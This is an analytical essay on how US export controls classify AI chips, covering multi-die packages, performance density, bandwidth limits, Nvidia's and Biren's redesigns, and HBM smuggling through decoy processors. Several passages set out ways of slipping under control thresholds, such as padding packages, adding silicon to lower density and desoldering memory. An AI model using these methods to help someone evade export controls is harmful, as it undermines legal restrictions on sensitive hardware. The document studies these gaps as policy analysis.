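Two packages on one circuit board are easier to classify than two dies in one package. The EAR define an assembly as a set of connected components that can be replaced as a unit and normally taken apart. A board that holds two one-die packages fits this definition. Each package remains a separate integrated circuit with a TPP of 1,200, and their total of 2,400 does not bring the board under 3A090.

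Links within a package are much faster than links across a board, which is a technical reason to treat the two arrangements differently. The legal distinction, however, depends on physical construction, not on how well the dies communicate. Two dies on an ordinary package substrate therefore count together even if the links between them are slow, and an unusually fast connection across a board does not make two packages count as one.

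ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one integrated circuit meeting the 3A090 parameters by itself. A server with eight one-die packages has a combined TPP of 9,600 but is outside 4A090. Replacing one of those packages with a four-die package brings the whole server under control.

Many computers already belong in another entry, for instance because they encrypt data. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries in its October 2023 revision. A computer that would otherwise fall under 4A003 moves to 4A003.z if it contains a 3A090 processor, and some products with encryption likewise move to 5A992.z. Previously, the controls referred more vaguely to any other listed item that met the thresholds.

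The first version of the ".z" paragraphs had the side effect of making some computers easier to export to much of the world if they contained an advanced chip. Some 4A003 computers had needed a licence for every country except Canada, on national security grounds, but those with a 3A090 processor now needed one only for certain countries in Group D. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) restored the older requirements that April. It also wanted to prevent companies from inserting a chip just to qualify for a more generous licence exception.

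### When the rules do add packages together

BIS could write a classification that adds performance across a board or a server. ECCN 4A003 has long used "adjusted peak performance", which combines the speeds of a computer's processors on 64-bit calculations. These calculations are more common in scientific work than in AI. A separate end-use control on supercomputers also depends on the capacity of the whole system. BIS chose to base 3A090 and 4A090 on the individual circuit instead.

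The data-centre control of November 2026 sets its cut-off at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. Morrison Foerster explain that linked data centres can count together, so an operator cannot necessarily stay below the cut-off by spreading processors over several buildings. But the control covers only products already in 3A090.a or b, 4A090 or a related ".z" entry. Because the one-die example packages are outside those entries, a data centre could buy several times the ten thousand that add up to exactly 12,000,000 without needing a licence under this control.

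BIS also required licence applicants to state the aggregate TPP of each item by adding up its integrated circuits, according to CustomsMobile's copy of Part 748 from August 2026. The total gave officials a measure of the computing power in the shipment, but it did not affect whether the item needed a licence.

### Chips for uses other than data centres

The exclusion for processors not designed or marketed for data centres applies only below a TPP of 4,800. It mainly benefits gaming and desktop products, which can be powerful but are not the obvious choice for training large AI models. A desktop processor with three of the example dies would qualify, but one with four would not, because its TPP would be exactly 4,800.

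A processor above that line that is not for data centres remains in 3A090 but may qualify for NAC or a related exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), which requires no notice to BIS. An exporter who uses NAC must submit the TPP, the performance density, and a datasheet or other document showing what the product is designed for and how it is marketed. These documents usually describe a finished product, and a bare die may not have its own.

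The entry does not specify whether the design and marketing that count are those of the die, the package or the board. Nvidia uses its AD102 die in the RTX 4090 for gamers and in the L40S for data centres. If the die's marketing counted, the L40S would disqualify every product with an AD102 from the exclusion, including the RTX 4090 D. That card has a performance density of about 7.7 and would fall under 3A090.a.2 without the exclusion. Nvidia's sale of it in China makes sense only if the exporter judges each finished product by its own design and marketing.

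That approach works well when one company designs the die and sells the finished card. It is less clear for a chiplet that several firms might buy. For example, a designer might offer a die with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 10 to makers of both desktop processors and servers. The phrase "not designed or marketed" most naturally means neither designed nor marketed, so the die would probably lose its exclusion because it was offered to server makers, even when shipped to a desktop company. The desktop package could later qualify for the exclusion if its maker designs and markets it only for desktops.

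The reverse case is harder. A designer may sell the die only for desktops, while a customer puts the resulting processors in servers and advertises them to data centres. Under another note in 3A090, an excluded processor does not bring the computer containing it into 4A090 or a ".z" entry. The server would therefore fall outside those entries, unless the customer's advertising counts as marketing the processor itself. There is a good argument that it should, because otherwise a company could keep the exclusion by leaving the advertising to its customers. But then another firm's actions after the sale could make the designer's classification wrong.

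Physical features indicate a product's intended use only at a late stage, when manufacturers build the card. A card with no display output and no fan of its own is plainly meant for a server, but an identical compute die can be used in a card that has both.

### What counts as one GPU

The industry has no settled way to count processors either. "GPU" (graphics processing unit), the usual name for the processors that Nvidia and AMD sell for AI, can mean a die or a package. AMD's MI250X has two compute dies in one package, which appear to software as two GPUs. Nvidia's B200 also has two compute dies in one package, but they appear to software as one GPU.

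Nvidia has twice changed what it counts as a GPU. It names its large server racks after the number of GPUs connected by NVLink, its high-speed link. The GB200 NVL72, announced in March 2024, was named for its 72 packages, each of which has two compute dies. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this had been a mistake and that the company would count dies. Nvidia announced the next generation as Vera Rubin NVL144, again with 72 two-die packages, and applied the new count to a smaller Blackwell system, the HGX B300 NVL16, which has eight packages. In January 2026 it went back to counting packages and presented the Rubin rack as Vera Rubin NVL72.

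The GPU count for the Rubin rack thus fell by half, while the number of packages and dies stayed the same. Anyone comparing 2025 and 2026 shipment figures has to check which count the seller used. A rack's total TPP is the same under both counts, so a limit set in TPP avoids the problem. Under a quota set in GPUs, the amount of hardware allowed could double or halve with a change in product names.

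## Tests of link speed, bandwidth and performance density

TPP measures only how fast a processor can do arithmetic. Training a large AI model also depends on how fast processors exchange data, because developers spread the work over thousands of them and each one regularly waits for results from the others. The first version of ECCN 3A090 had one condition for arithmetic and another for links. BIS dropped the link condition after a year and adopted a ratio of computing to silicon area. Bandwidth limits returned in 2025 and 2026, mainly for memory.

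### The October 2022 test

A chip fell under 3A090 in October 2022 only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, had to reach 4,800. It also needed an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate over all inputs and outputs" (ArentFox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022) of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The exporter added up both directions of every link, so a link that could send and receive 50 gigabytes per second at once counted as 100. Links to volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, did not count.

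The wording also covered chips that were "programmable to have" such a rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid the control by switching off links in software. But a chip with fast processing and permanently slow links was outside the entry. It fell under the less restrictive 3A991.p, which required a chip to meet only one of the two thresholds. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, told its staff that either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 gigabytes per second was enough.

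The 600-gigabyte condition applied to data moving to or from other integrated circuits, but the rule did not specify whether it meant dies or packages, as the chip research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out in *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*. In a package with two compute dies, each die is an integrated circuit, and so is the package. The link between the dies counts toward the 600 if the exporter measures one die, but not if the exporter measures the whole package, because the link is then internal. Links within a package are so much faster than links between packages that this choice can decide whether the chip meets the condition.

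### Biren's BR100

Biren, a Shanghai company founded in 2019, had presented a processor of this kind in August 2022. The BR100 has two compute dies made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, with 77 billion transistors on 1,074 square millimetres, according to AIwire's *Chinese Startup Biren Details BR100 GPU* (2022). The link between the dies carries 896 gigabytes per second, more than twice as much as the link in AMD's MI250X, according to ServeTheHome's *Biren BR100 GPU for Datacenter Compute and AI Workloads*. The smaller BR104 has only one of these dies.

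The BR100 had eight external links to other processors, which Biren calls BLink, at 64 gigabytes per second each. A CXL connection, which links a processor to the rest of the server, added another 128, for a total of 640 gigabytes per second. After the rule appeared, Biren cut the number of BLinks to seven, which lowered the total to 576.

| | BR100 as announced | BR100 with seven BLinks | BR104 |
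|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8-bit operations (trillions per second) × 8 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Links leaving the package (GB/s) | 640 | 576 | 384 |
| Link built into each die for a second die (GB/s) | 896 | 896 | 896, inactive |

Biren removed one link from the BR100 without reducing its arithmetic performance. This took the chip out of 3A090 if the item is the package, but not if it is the die, because the link between the dies exceeds 600 gigabytes per second by itself. It is also unclear whether the link on the BR104's die should count, since it has the same 896-gigabyte-per-second speed but no second die to connect to. The phrase "programmable to have" suggests that a disabled link should count if software could turn it back on, but it is less helpful for a working link with nothing at the other end.

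SemiAnalysis thought BIS should restrict both products. It argued that American officials had no way to check whether the eighth BLink was disabled, and that Chinese packaging companies could take BR104s apart and reassemble the dies as BR100s. The second objection is weaker, because separating a die from an interposer without damaging its thousands of tiny contacts would be hard in volume, and SemiAnalysis gives no example of anyone doing it.

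Without waiting for an official answer, TSMC suspended shipments to Biren while its lawyers studied the rule, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware relayed with some caution in *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to China's GPU Specialist, Biren*. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Biren and 12 other Chinese entities to the Entity List for developing advanced computing chips. From then on, foundries using American technology generally needed a licence to supply Biren, whatever the speed of its chips' links.

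### Nvidia's A800 and H800

Nvidia's processors at the time had a single compute die, so the company could pass the link test without any dispute about dies and packages. The A100, introduced in 2020, was just above both limits, with a TPP of 4,992 and 600 gigabytes per second over NVLink. In November 2022 Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which has the same arithmetic performance but only 400 gigabytes per second over NVLink. It later released the H800, a version of the newer H100.

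| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| NVLink (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| Under 3A090 by the 2022 test? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 19.4 |

The ordinary connection to the server adds 64 gigabytes per second to the A800's total and 128 to the H800's, but both totals are still below 600.

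A slower link reduces performance less than it reduces bandwidth, because programmers can have a processor send one batch of results while it calculates the next. If the calculation takes longer than the transfer, the slower link adds almost no time. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. It had to write special software to manage the traffic between them, but the model was competitive with the best American ones of the time. The 2022 test thus allowed Chinese buyers to import chips with the computing power of an H100 and make up for much of the missing bandwidth with engineering.

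### The change to performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that some chips outside the original test "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The revised entry has no link condition, so the A800 and H800 came under control on their TPP alone. (In one reply to a commenter, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter. This looks like a mistake, since the new entry measures only TPP and performance density.)

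Removing the link test dealt with powerful chips that had slow connections. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of advanced logic. BIS said this was meant to stop buyers from getting round the threshold with many smaller data-centre chips that would together be as powerful as restricted ones. An official told reporters on a call that the density test was meant to prevent "chiplet workarounds" in which someone strings chips together, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes*. John Lorenz, an analyst at the research company Yole, told the journalist Junko Yoshida that the industry had discussed chiplets as a way past manufacturing limits, and that they might now also be a way past export controls.

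The density test makes it harder to avoid the controls by dividing a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia divided the H100 design into four equal dies and sold each in its own package, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the threshold of 4,800. But dividing a die also divides its area, so each quarter would keep the H100's density of 19.4, far above the limit of 5.92. Nvidia would have to divide the design into ten equal dies to escape 3A090, because the density test begins at a TPP of 1,600 and each tenth would have about 1,580.

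Each tenth would measure about 81 square millimetres before adding circuits for links. That is close to the upper end of the range that Graening and colleagues found cheapest for chiplets at 7 nanometres, so the pieces would not be unreasonably small. The poor connection between separate packages protects the control. If a packaging company put the ten dies into one package, their TPP would count together again.

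Chips made with older processes tend to have lower performance density because less computing fits on each square millimetre. The density test therefore most affects chips that get a lot of computing from little silicon, which are also the most attractive to combine. BIS could have lowered the TPP threshold to 1,600 for all chips, but that would also have covered large, slow chips that are poorly suited to building a training cluster.

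### From density to area

The classification of a data-centre processor with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 4,800 depends on its performance density. It falls under 3A090.a if the density is at least 5.92. Below that, it falls under 3A090.b if the density is at least 1.6 and the TPP is at least 2,400, or if the density is at least 3.2 and the TPP is lower. Designers start with a performance target and decide how much silicon to use, so the table converts these densities into the largest area at which a processor still falls under each paragraph. A processor with a larger area of advanced silicon than the last column shows is outside 3A090.

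| TPP | Paragraph a, up to (mm²) | Paragraph b, up to (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 270 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 338 | 625 |
| 2,399 | 405 | 750 |
| 2,400 | 405 | 1,500 |
| 3,600 | 608 | 2,250 |
| 4,799 | 811 | 2,999 |

The last value for paragraph a is close to the size of an A100. A processor of about the A100's size and performance has a performance density of about 5.92, so paragraph a in effect covers smaller chips that use silicon as efficiently as the A100.

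When TPP rises from 2,399 to 2,400, the total die area needed to fall outside the entry doubles, from a little over 750 square millimetres to more than 1,500. An ordinary die can be no larger than 858 square millimetres, so only the smaller area fits on one die.

### Which silicon counts

The technical note on density counts the full area of every logic die made with a "non-planar transistor architecture". In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon, whereas in a non-planar one the channel stands up as a fin or the controlling electrode wraps around it. This lets manufacturers shrink the transistor without losing control of the current. Most logic processes from the 16- and 14-nanometre generation onward are non-planar.

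The package with two example dies has a performance density of 2,400 ÷ 400, or 6.0, and falls under paragraph a. If the designer adds an input/output die of 300 square millimetres made with a non-planar process, the density drops to 2,400 ÷ 700, or 3.4. The package then falls under paragraph b, where a data-centre chip can qualify for the Notified Advanced Computing exception. If the foundry makes the extra die with a planar process, its area does not count, and the density stays at 6.0.

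Input/output dies are cheaper to make on an old process, but under the area rule a designer can lower a chip's performance density by choosing a slightly newer process than necessary. Such a choice need not be unusual or suspicious, since AMD's 12-nanometre input/output die for its second EPYC generation already used a non-planar process. The formula does not require the added area to contribute to the chip's arithmetic.

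Processing units on a planar die raise a chip's performance density, because they count toward TPP while the area calculation excludes the die. If a processor has only planar dies, the formula divides by zero. The sensible reading is that such a chip has no performance density and comes under 3A090 only if its TPP reaches 4,800, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not address the case in the text it printed in 2025.

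The note does not define "logic die" either. An interposer that contains only wiring is clearly not a logic die, and neither is a blank piece of silicon that supports a thinned die. A cache die is harder to classify because it stores data, but foundries make it with the same processes as compute dies. The most natural reading of the note is that a cache die counts as a logic die, because the wording separates logic from memory products such as DRAM, and cache is normally part of a logic chip.

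High-bandwidth memory may raise the same issue. Each stack has a base die that controls the memory dies above it, and some manufacturers use an advanced logic process to make the base die for the newest generation, HBM4. If these base dies count as logic dies, four of them at just over 100 square millimetres each would add more than 400 square millimetres to the applicable area. Switching to this memory would then reduce the density of the two-die example from 6.0 to below 3.0, with no other change to the design.

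### Stacked dies

When one logic die is stacked on another, the exporter adds their areas. Two example dies in a stack occupy 200 square millimetres of the package but have an applicable area of 400, so their performance density is 6.0, the same as when they lie side by side. Calculating it from the footprint instead would double it to 12.

AMD's MI300X shows how much the method can matter. Each of its compute dies has a TPP of about 2,615 and an area of about 115 square millimetres, and sits on a larger die of about 370. A hypothetical product could use a single compute die with different amounts of the supporting silicon:

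| Silicon in the package | Applicable area (mm²) | Density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die alone | 115 | 22.7 | a |
| Compute die on one lower die | 485 | 5.4 | b |
| Compute die with all four lower dies | 1,595 | 1.6 (1.64 before rounding) | b |

In the middle row, the compute die lies entirely above the lower die, so the footprint is 370 square millimetres. A density based on the footprint would be 7.1 and put the product in paragraph a, but counting every layer puts it in paragraph b.

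This method is fair to designers who stack dies instead of spreading them out, but it also rewards them for stacking cache under a processor. The cache does not change TPP, but it can keep the processing units busy more of the time. A designer who puts 200 square millimetres of advanced cache under each of two example dies lowers the package's performance density from 6.0 to 3.0 and probably makes the package faster.

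### Escaping through low density

The package in the last row of the table is almost outside 3A090. If AMD reduced the speed of its single compute die by 3%, the performance density would drop below 1.6, and no paragraph of 3A090 would apply. The package would then have about an eighth of an MI300X's arithmetic performance and all of the MI300X's input/output and cache silicon.

Any data-centre chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 has to meet the same condition to escape the controls. It needs more than 1,500 square millimetres of advanced logic at the bottom of the range and about 3,000 at the top, which only a multi-die or wafer-scale product can provide. A wafer-scale processor is a theoretical possibility at best, because the whole wafer would have to stay below the total performance of one A100. The area is realistic for packages with several dies. Lorenz thought that an H100 equivalent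 made by SMIC would need about 3,000 square millimetres, which he called "outrageous" for a die, but the MI300X already has about 2,400 spread over twelve dies.

The silicon might not cost much. A designer could put eight example dies in a package and permanently limit each to a quarter of its speed, for a TPP of 2,400 on 1,600 square millimetres. With about 300 dies on a wafer and a yield of 82%, one wafer provides enough working dies for 30 such packages, or for 123 packages of two full-speed dies. At an assumed price of $15,000 per wafer, the silicon costs about $490 for each eight-die package and $120 for each two-die package. Larger substrates and more assembly steps would add to the cost, but AI processors sell for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

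Power is not an obvious obstacle either. Slower circuits can run at a lower voltage, and the energy of each switching operation falls with the square of the voltage. Going from 0.9 to 0.65 volts would cut that energy by almost half. Part of the saving would be lost because four times as much silicon leaks more current, even when idle, and data has to travel further between dies.

The better argument against such a product is that the buyer has a cheaper alternative. Two separate packages, each with one die of a little over 750 square millimetres and a TPP of 2,399, provide almost 4,800 in total, and both are outside the entry. Together they use about 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. A single package with the same performance needs twice as much to stay outside the entry. Its only advantage is a faster connection between its dies, which helps with training but perhaps not enough to justify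 double the silicon.

After October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, L20 and L2 for China, all with a TPP below 2,400. The H20 uses the H100's large die, with some arithmetic circuits disabled to reduce its TPP to 2,368. The disabled circuits still count towards the die area, so its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which paragraph b would apply. No maker seems to have sold a data-centre processor designed to exploit the gap above a TPP of 2,400.

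That could change if a customer had a use for the extra silicon. AMD's first V-Cache die holds 64 megabytes on roughly 40 square millimetres. At that rate, the 1,100 square millimetres that two example dies need to reach the limit would hold about 1.7 gigabytes of cache, nearly seven times as much as an MI300X has. Such a processor could be very good at running AI models, as opposed to training them, and its low performance density would result from a sensible design.

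Designs that merely slow the silicon down also carry a risk. The eight-die package could reach a TPP of 9,600 if someone removed the speed limit. As with disabled dies, the lower figure is safe only if the limit is permanent. SemiAnalysis had already raised this point about Biren, whose published performance assumed a clock speed that could easily change.

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

The H20 was outside 3A090 but was still a capable chip for some purposes. Nvidia gave it 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100's 3,350, and kept the full 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. It would have met the 2022 test's threshold for link speed, but not the one for processing performance.

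Memory bandwidth matters most when a trained language model generates text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read most of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read that amount about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. The H20 could therefore generate text faster for a single user, even though it has only 15% of the H100's TPP. When the processor serves many users at once, it can read each parameter once and use it for several of them, so arithmetic speed matters more and the H100 is faster.

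In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other D:5 countries. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The stated concern was that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD faced a similar requirement for its MI308.

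The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this by notifying companies, without changing the thresholds in 3A090. It had created such a procedure in its October 2022 rule, which lets it tell an individual company that a shipment needs a licence because of the risk of use in a supercomputer. The notice can be oral if a written one follows within two working days. This method is fast, but a company that has not received a notice may not know what the limits are. Nvidia's public description gave no numerical thresholds and did not specify whether links between dies in one package counted as interconnect.

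The restriction did not remain a ban for long. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock it could no longer sell. In July 2025, however, the US government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the chips in China. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying them.

### The limits of January 2026

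On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in return for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. Case-by-case review is open only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the type of memory in HBM stacks.

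| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Half a B200: one die, four memory stacks | 18,000 | 4,000 | Yes |

The MI325X falls just under the TPP limit, which suggests that officials chose the products first and the numbers afterwards. Half a B200 would also fall within the limits, but other conditions make that hard to exploit. The rule's summary restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule was published. The policy also caps exports at half of a chip's American shipments, so the cap would be zero for a chip designed only for China.

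Unlike the 2022 test, the new rule accounts for multi-die packages in its definitions. Applicants must report "interconnect bandwidth", which again means the traffic in both directions over all inputs and outputs, but BIS excludes links to other integrated circuits in the same package. The BR100's 896-gigabyte link would therefore not count, and the total after Biren's redesign would be 576. Putting more dies in a package can lower the reported figure, because traffic that used to run between packages now stays inside one. This does not currently affect the outcome, because the rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth.

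Memory bandwidth is harder to reduce by rearranging dies. BIS counts traffic to DRAM wherever the memory is and however the processor reaches it, unless the exporter has already counted it as interconnect. In an MI300X, the compute dies reach memory through the dies beneath them. Because those links are inside the package, they cannot count as interconnect, and the exporter must count all the memory traffic. If a processor reaches memory in another package over an external link, the exporter can report that traffic as interconnect, which has no limit. A chip with 6,400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to its own memory could therefore have another 900 to memory in other packages and still qualify.

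The definitions are less clear for an unpackaged die. It has no neighbours on "the same package", so its links to future neighbours could count as interconnect, and it may have no memory, so its memory bandwidth could be zero. This is unlikely to matter much for the current policy, which BIS wrote for commercial products, but it would matter if BIS used the same definitions in 3A090 itself.

An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment there and confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so processors made and packaged in Taiwan have to pass through the United States before they go to China. Shipments directly from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial.

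The case-by-case policy does not clearly cover the H20. It appears in a section on chips that are already in 3A090 and related entries, and the H20 is not in them. However, the rule's summary extends the policy to chips less advanced than the H200, and it would be strange for BIS to treat the H20 more strictly than the more powerful H200.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change in a press release, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). House committee records show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, in some cases over other agencies'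 objections (Stanciuc, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, 2026).

Far fewer chips had arrived by the summer. The committee's records list the licences as "Approved, not shipped", and in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also controlled purchases, and in August it let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company was thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 units, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

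## Memory stacks inside and outside the processor package

The January 2026 limits apply to the memory bandwidth of finished processors. Paragraph 3A090.c, added in December 2024, covers HBM shipped by itself. A stack that needs a licence for export to China when shipped by itself may not need one after a packaging company has bonded it next to a weak processor.

### Why memory holds a processor back

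The base die of an HBM stack has very closely spaced microbumps, so a packaging company can place the stack beside a processor on a silicon interposer, as Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* explains. Ordinary memory sits further away on the circuit board and has far fewer wires to the processor.

Adding arithmetic units to a processor that is already waiting for data does not make it faster. According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei uses the same Ascend 950 compute die in two products with different memory. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, and reaches 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT uses HBM and reaches 4 terabytes per second. With the 70-gigabyte language model from the H20 example, the 950PR could read all the parameters about 23 times a second and the 950DT about 57 times. Huawei aims the 950PR at "prefill", the stage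 in which a model processes the user's prompt, because prefill needs more arithmetic for each byte of data.

China's own AI processors relied on imported HBM, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed the memory under export controls.

### The density test for memory

Under 3A090.c, HBM is controlled if its memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second, divided by the area of the package or stack in square millimetres, is greater than 2. BIS used a density instead of a plain bandwidth limit so that designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. The paragraph also covers DRAM that does not follow the industry's HBM standard if its bandwidth density exceeds the same threshold.

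HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B200, reaches 1,229 gigabytes per second per stack, according to the reference article *High Bandwidth Memory*. Each of the B200's stacks covers a little over 100 square millimetres. At 110 square millimetres, the bandwidth density is about 11 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The table uses the same area for every generation. Actual sizes differ somewhat, but not enough to bring the density of any of these stacks below 2.

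| Generation | Top bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Density at 110 mm² | Area at which density falls to 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 2.8 | 154 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 4.2 | 231 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 7.4 | 410 |
| HBM3E | 1,229 | 11.2 | 615 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 18.6 | 1,024 |

The licence requirement covers Macau and the D:5 countries, plus companies based there that take delivery elsewhere. BIS applies a presumption of denial unless the recipient is foreign-owned, such as an American company's plant in China. A licence exception lets American and allied companies send HBM to packaging plants that such companies own and operate, provided they track what goes out and comes back. The exception stops at a density of 3.3, so it is of little use for anything newer than HBM2. BIS also issued a temporary general licence for some HBM supply chains, which expires on 31 December 2026.

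A density test stops designers from avoiding the control by using many small stacks, but exporters could defeat it by adding empty space to a package. If a stack is inside a package, the exporter uses the area of the whole package to calculate density. A single HBM3E stack in a package 25 millimetres square has a density of 1,229 ÷ 625, or 1.97, which is below the threshold even though the package contains no processor. Four stacks would need a package about 50 millimetres square, and packages for AI processors can be that large. BIS could reply that an almost empty package is a sham, but its explanation of the test does not require the package to be full.

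### Memory packaged with logic

BIS excluded packages that combine HBM and logic from 3A090.c "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". Exporters instead classify these packages by their computing performance, under paragraphs a and b. BIS was concerned about HBM as a stand-alone product and considered the controls on finished processors sufficient for the memory inside them, but this is true only if the memory is not removed from the package.

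BIS foresaw that exporters might try to evade the control by attaching an HBM stack to a simple controller and calling the result a processor. HBM therefore remains under 3A090.c even when a manufacturer has permanently attached it to a logic die that is designed as a control interface and contains the circuits for sending and receiving the memory's signals.

A weak but working processor is harder to classify. Suppose a package holds one example die and four HBM3E stacks. Its TPP is 1,200, so it is outside paragraphs a and b, yet its memory bandwidth is 4,916 gigabytes per second, slightly more than an H200's. The compute die costs about $60 to make at the wafer price assumed earlier, while the four stacks would sell for about $16,000 at the black-market price reported in November 2026.

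Nearly all of this package's value lies in its memory, but it is a processor in the ordinary engineering sense, since the memory only holds data for the die to work on. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* argues that processing can hardly be the dominant function when the value is distributed this way. That conclusion is sensible for an extreme case, but value is an awkward measure of function. HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an ordinary Nvidia AI processor, whose main function is undoubtedly processing.

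The ratio of memory bandwidth to TPP does not settle it either. The H200 has 0.3 gigabytes per second for each unit of TPP, the H20 has 1.7 and the example package has 4.1. The H20 is lopsided by this measure, but customers bought it to run AI models. When BIS restricted it in April 2025, it did so by notifying Nvidia individually, which suggests that it did not think 3A090.c already applied. (This is weak evidence about "dominant function", because a package of more than 2,000 square millimetres would have put the H20 below the density threshold anyway.)

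A better sign would be how much of the memory's bandwidth the processor can use. There is no obvious engineering reason to buy a fast HBM3E stack and connect it to a die that can use only a twentieth of its bandwidth. An investigator could also look for software, repeat customers and servers that contain the chip. BIS could write such criteria into the technical note. Until it does, exporters of unusual products have to interpret the two undefined words themselves.

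Even if the package is outside 3A090.c, the exporter may need a licence because of the buyer. For example, an exporter who knows that the stacks are going to Huawei is subject to Entity List restrictions. The licence requirement also applies to transfers within China. When a workshop removes a stack and sells it, the stack is loose HBM again, so the sale should need an American licence, though sellers in that trade are unlikely to apply for one.

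### Reports of recovered memory

SemiAnalysis first described such a route in April 2025. It said CoAsia Electronics, the sole distributor of Samsung's HBM in Greater China, was supplying HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese chip design company. Faraday had SPIL, a packaging company in the ASE group, combine the memory with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, according to the passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*. Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could reportedly remove the memory.

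Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the *Taipei Times*, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." By September 2025 SemiAnalysis believed the flow had stopped, and in February 2026 the online publication AI Frontiers described the breach as apparently contained, TechRadar reports.

In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that the technique was catching on. One smuggler, with a background in the South Korean chip industry, runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for data centres but give it a reason to order Samsung and SK Hynix HBM in volume. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia bond the memory and the processor to one substrate, and the firm ships the package to Hong Kong as an ordinary processor.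 Couriers take it into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops in Shenzhen then heat the package to loosen the solder, pry off the HBM3E and throw the processor away.

In *HBM smuggling*, Stan (2026) recounts that a Shenzhen broker put the price of an HBM stack at about $4,000. *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026), an article on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, gives the previous year's price as a few hundred dollars. Most buyers are reportedly Huawei's customers, and Huawei has told some of them to find their own memory.

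These accounts contradict Wang on whether removal is possible, but they also report that heat often warps or cracks the stacks. A workshop can afford to ruin many stacks at $4,000 each. A decoy's designer also has an advantage over someone dismantling a genuine AI processor, because the decoy's connection between memory and logic never has to work well or last long.

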